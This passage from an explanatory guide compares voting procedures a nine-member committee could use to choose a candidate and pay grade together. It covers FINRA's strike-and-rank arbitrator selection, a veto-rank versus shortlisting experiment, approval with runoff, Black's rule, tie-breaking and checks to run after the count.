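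For the nine members, these questions lead to a joint majority vote, with a fallback in case of a cycle. This is because their preferences about the candidate depend on the pay grade and vice versa, they have only four pairs to rank, and they want different things.

### Striking names and ranking the rest

A committee can also combine two rules. Arbitration bodies do this when the two sides of a dispute have to agree on a private judge. One such body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's *12402. Cases with One Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

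1. An algorithm produces a list of ten qualified arbitrators.
2. Each separately represented party may strike up to four names for any reason. It ranks the rest, giving 1 to its first choice.
3. FINRA removes every name that any party struck and adds up the parties' ranks for the others.
4. The available arbitrator with the lowest total gets the case.

The strikes work like vetoes and the ranks like a Borda count. Two parties can strike at most eight of the ten names, so at least two remain, but three separately represented parties could strike all ten. According to FINRA's *How Parties Select Arbitrators*, if nobody on the combined list can serve, the algorithm picks another arbitrator at random. Parties can challenge that person only for a specific cause, such as bias.

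According to FINRA (2026), these random appointments have proved unpopular. In August 2026, FINRA proposed giving the parties a new list instead. When an arbitrator is replaced mid-case, the list would usually have five names and each side could strike two, so at least one name would always remain.

The American Arbitration Association's *Labor Arbitration Rules* (2007) set no limit on how many names each side may strike from the list. If the two sides approve nobody in common, the association appoints someone else from its panel without sending another list, so parties that strike too many names leave the choice to the association.

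A committee of nine cannot give every member an absolute strike, because four members could remove all four pairs. It could instead give each member one strike and require three strikes to remove a pair, so that at most three pairs are removed. If everyone strikes their last choice, Ada-high gets three strikes and Ben-high gets six, so both are removed.

The committee still has to specify in its rules how to count the ranks, because the method changes the winner here. If it follows FINRA and uses the ranks that members submitted with their strikes, Ada-low wins with the lower total, 19 to Ben-low's 20. If members rank only the two surviving pairs, Ben-low wins 5–4.

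Strategic strikes are also a danger. If groups 1 and 2 strike Ben-low and groups 3 and 4 strike Ada-low, both compromises disappear and Ada-high wins.

### An alternative for two sides: shortlisting

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, compare two procedures for choosing from an odd number of options. In veto-rank, each side simultaneously strikes just under half the list and ranks the rest. In shortlisting, one side picks just over half the list, and the other chooses the winner from those. With five options, that means two strikes each or a shortlist of three.

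If both sides are sincere, veto-rank picks a winner that is at least as good for each side as its middle option, and no other option is better for both. But sincerity may not be the best strategy. Suppose one side ranks five options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the other ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*. If both strike *d* and *e*, then *a* and *b* tie and a lottery decides. The first side can make *a* the winner by striking *b* instead of *d*. But if the second side also strikes *a* instead of *d*, the winner is *c*, which both like less than *a* or *b*.

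De Clippel and colleagues prove that when the sides vote strategically, no procedure in which both act at once can guarantee both good properties, but shortlisting can. The side that goes first can shortlist its own top three of the five options, so it never has to accept less than its middle option. Any three options include at least one of the other side's top three, so that side can also get its middle option or better.

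Going first is an advantage. In the example, the first side can shortlist *a*, *d* and *e*, and the other side's best choice is then *a*. A coin toss can decide who goes first.

The experiment involved 158 New York University students, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. They played 40 rounds in changing pairs, with five options worth between nothing and $1 to each player. A result counted as bad if another option was better for both players, or if the result gave either player less than that player's own middle option.

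| Preferences | Sincere ballots under veto-rank | Bad results, veto-rank | Bad results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed, with a compromise both rank second | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, one side's favourite being the other's last choice | 26% | 21% | 10% |

The difference was statistically significant in every case except the one with a compromise option. In that case, some players who received a shortlist without the compromise punished the other side by choosing an option that was worse for both. Of the players who went first, 42 per cent put the compromise on the shortlist, perhaps because they expected this. Committee members have to keep working together, so they may resent a one-sided shortlist even more.

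Shortlisting's monetary advantage was small. When the players disagreed only over the top two options, it raised their combined earnings from about $1.67 to $1.72 a round, out of a possible $1.75.

De Clippel and colleagues also looked for strategic ballots in real arbitration cases from New Jersey between 1985 and 1996. They found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two cases, with no experience of either between the cases. The employer reversed the order in about a third of these instances. The reversals are only suggestive of strategic ranking, since a different kind of dispute might call for a different arbitrator.

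Shortlisting would suit a department and a finance office that must agree on an appointment. It does not suit the nine members, who do not form two united sides. Groups 3 and 4 both prefer Ben-low to either of Ada's pairs, but one ranks Ben-high last and the other first.

### Approval followed by a majority vote

When the list of options is long, a committee can choose two finalists by approval and then decide between them by majority vote. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) models this with a ballot on which voters rank the options and draw a line below the last one they approve. The committee could count both rounds from one set of these ballots. Holding the second vote later would leave time to check the finalists' references, but it would also let members react to the first result.

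If each of the nine members marks two pairs, Ada-low and Ben-low reach the final with six and five marks respectively, and Ben-low wins it 5–4. Across the 81 patterns of sincere marking considered earlier, Ben-low wins outright in 56, compared with 25 under approval alone. Ada-low wins in 15 and Ada-high in one. In the other nine, the winner depends on how the committee breaks a tie for a place in the final. Ben-high never wins, because it loses to every possible opponent.

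The main risk with candidate-grade pairs is a final between two grades for the same person. If group 3 marks three pairs and everyone else marks two, Ada-high and Ada-low get six marks each and Ben-low gets five. Ada-low then wins the final 7–2, and the committee never votes between Ada and Ben.

Delemazure and colleagues examine several ways to choose more varied finalists. One adds the two options' marks and subtracts half a mark for every voter who marked both. Here, Ada's two pairs score 12 − 3 = 9, while Ben-low with either of Ada's pairs scores 11 − 1 = 10, so Ben-low reaches the final and wins 5–4. Under this method, extra support for a winning option can sometimes make it lose, which cannot happen when the two most-marked options go through. A simpler remedy is to take the most-marked pair for each of the two leading candidates, provided the committee is undecided about the person.

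Members can also mark a weak pair so that the pair they prefer faces it in the final. Suppose each member's sincere ballot marks two pairs, but three of the four members in groups 1 and 2 also mark Ben-high. Ben-high then has six marks and takes Ben-low's place in the final, where Ada-low beats it 6–3. Delemazure and colleagues prove that no version of the method can rule out all strategic voting without sometimes electing an option that everyone ranks below another.

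### Majority first, with Borda as the fallback

Black's rule elects Ben-low, the Condorcet winner, in the original nine-member committee. In the altered committee, the majorities form a cycle, so the rule uses Borda and elects Ada-low.

In *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) quote an old complaint by Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick that Black's rule is "somewhat ad hoc", and respond by deriving it from four conditions. One condition compares two options when there is no Condorcet winner and only one of the two has supporters who place anything between it and its rival. Each of the two then scores one point for every supporter and one for every option that its supporters place in between. In the original committee, this count would reproduce the one-point Borda lead that group 2 gives Ada-low.

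That lead does not affect the result under Black's rule because the original committee has a Condorcet winner. The theorem does not fully answer the complaint, since another of its four conditions simply requires the Condorcet winner to come first, which leaves open why the gaps should matter only in a cycle. Even so, Black's rule gives a committee a clear order of priorities, and the chair can apply it to one set of ranked ballots.

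The Borda fallback can elect an option that loses to every option in the cycle. Electowiki's *Black's method* gives an example with three voters and eight options, in which A, B and C form a cycle and every voter ranks X third. X loses 2–1 to each of A, B and C, but wins on Borda points because each of those three is some voter's last choice. The committee can prevent this by counting Borda points only among the options in the cycle.

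Borda's other weakness is that its result depends on which options are listed. If the altered committee adds Ben-entry just below Ben-low in every ranking, there is still no Condorcet winner, but Ben-low now wins by 24 points to 20. Counting only the pairs in the cycle does not help, because Ben-entry beats Ada-low 5–4 and joins the cycle.

Another fallback gives a different winner. Barberà and Bossert describe Pierre Daunou's 1803 proposal, which removes options that lose to all the others and then holds a plurality vote. In the altered committee, it removes Ben-high, and Ben-low wins with four votes to Ada-high's three and Ada-low's two. The committee must therefore choose its fallback before it knows whether it will need one.

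### What to settle before the vote

The same applies to ties. A majority vote is the natural way to break a tie between two pairs. When Ada-low and Ben-low tie under veto, for example, it elects Ben-low 5–4. If three or more pairs tie, the chair can look for one that beats each of the others in a majority vote. If there is none, the chair can compare Borda points among the tied pairs, then draw lots if a tie remains. A casting vote would give the chair more power than anyone else.

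Members should vote in secret and hand in their ballots at the same time. FINRA does not require parties to show their rankings to their opponents. In a small committee, publishing complete rankings may reveal who cast them even without names, so the chair should announce only the totals and two-way results. Someone without a vote should count the ballots.

The committee also needs a rule for missing ballots. FINRA treats a party that returns no list on time as having no strikes and no preferences, and the AAA treats it as accepting every name. A committee can count a blank ballot as neutral, which under Borda means 1.5 points for each of the four pairs. Even then, an absence can change the result, so absent members should be able to vote in writing. If one member of group 3 is missing, for example, the vote between Ben-low and Ada-low is a 4–4 tie.

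Finally, the chosen candidate may refuse the grade. Suppose the committee votes on the candidate first, chooses Ben, and then sets the low grade. If Ben refuses it and the first vote still binds the committee, the only pair left is Ben-high, which six members rank last. Under the committee's rules, a candidate's selection should lapse if the candidate refuses the grade.

If a candidate refuses the offer after a joint vote, the chair should remove that pair from the ballots and apply the same rule again. If Ben refuses the low grade, the next offer is Ada-low under majority, Borda or veto. This gives Ben less reason to bluff, because refusing the low grade will not get him the high one.

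Before the vote, the chair could ask both finalists which grades they would accept. FINRA's proposal for short lists includes a similar step, in which staff check that arbitrators are available before the parties see their names. The chair should remove any pair of candidate and grade that a finalist rules out. The answers should be binding, because otherwise a finalist could claim to want only the high grade and accept the low one later.

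### Checks after the count

Once the committee has a result, three checks can show whether the rule has caused a problem. The checks require full rankings, so the committee should collect these even if the rule uses only part of each one.

- Do most members rank the winner last? Kizilkaya and Kempe treat avoiding this as the minimum protection against a bad result. Ben-high fails this check, while Ada-low and Ben-low pass easily.
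- Does another pair beat the winner in a two-way vote? Among the nine members' four pairs, only Ben-low passes. In a cycle every pair fails this check, so a failure does not prove that a better choice was available.
- Could one different ballot have changed the winner? The chair can find out by replacing each ballot in turn with every other possible one and recounting. With nine members and four pairs, a spreadsheet can do this quickly.

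The nine-member committee fails the last check under every rule considered here. Ada-low leads by only one point under Borda, and the majority result would reverse if one of Ben-low's five supporters preferred Ada-low. These narrow margins reflect how evenly the committee is divided more than they reflect the rule. A more useful warning sign is that a member could have changed the result by misreporting their preferences, as one member can under Borda.

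Failing one of these checks does not justify a new vote. If it did, the losing side would have a reason to fill in its rankings so that the winner failed. Members would also know more about one another's ballots the second time, which makes strategic voting easier. In this committee, a new vote under a different rule could replace one side's winner with the other's. The committee should recount if someone miscounted, and vote again only if someone broke the agreed procedure. Otherwise the result stands, and the committee can use what it learned when it chooses a rule for the next appointment.
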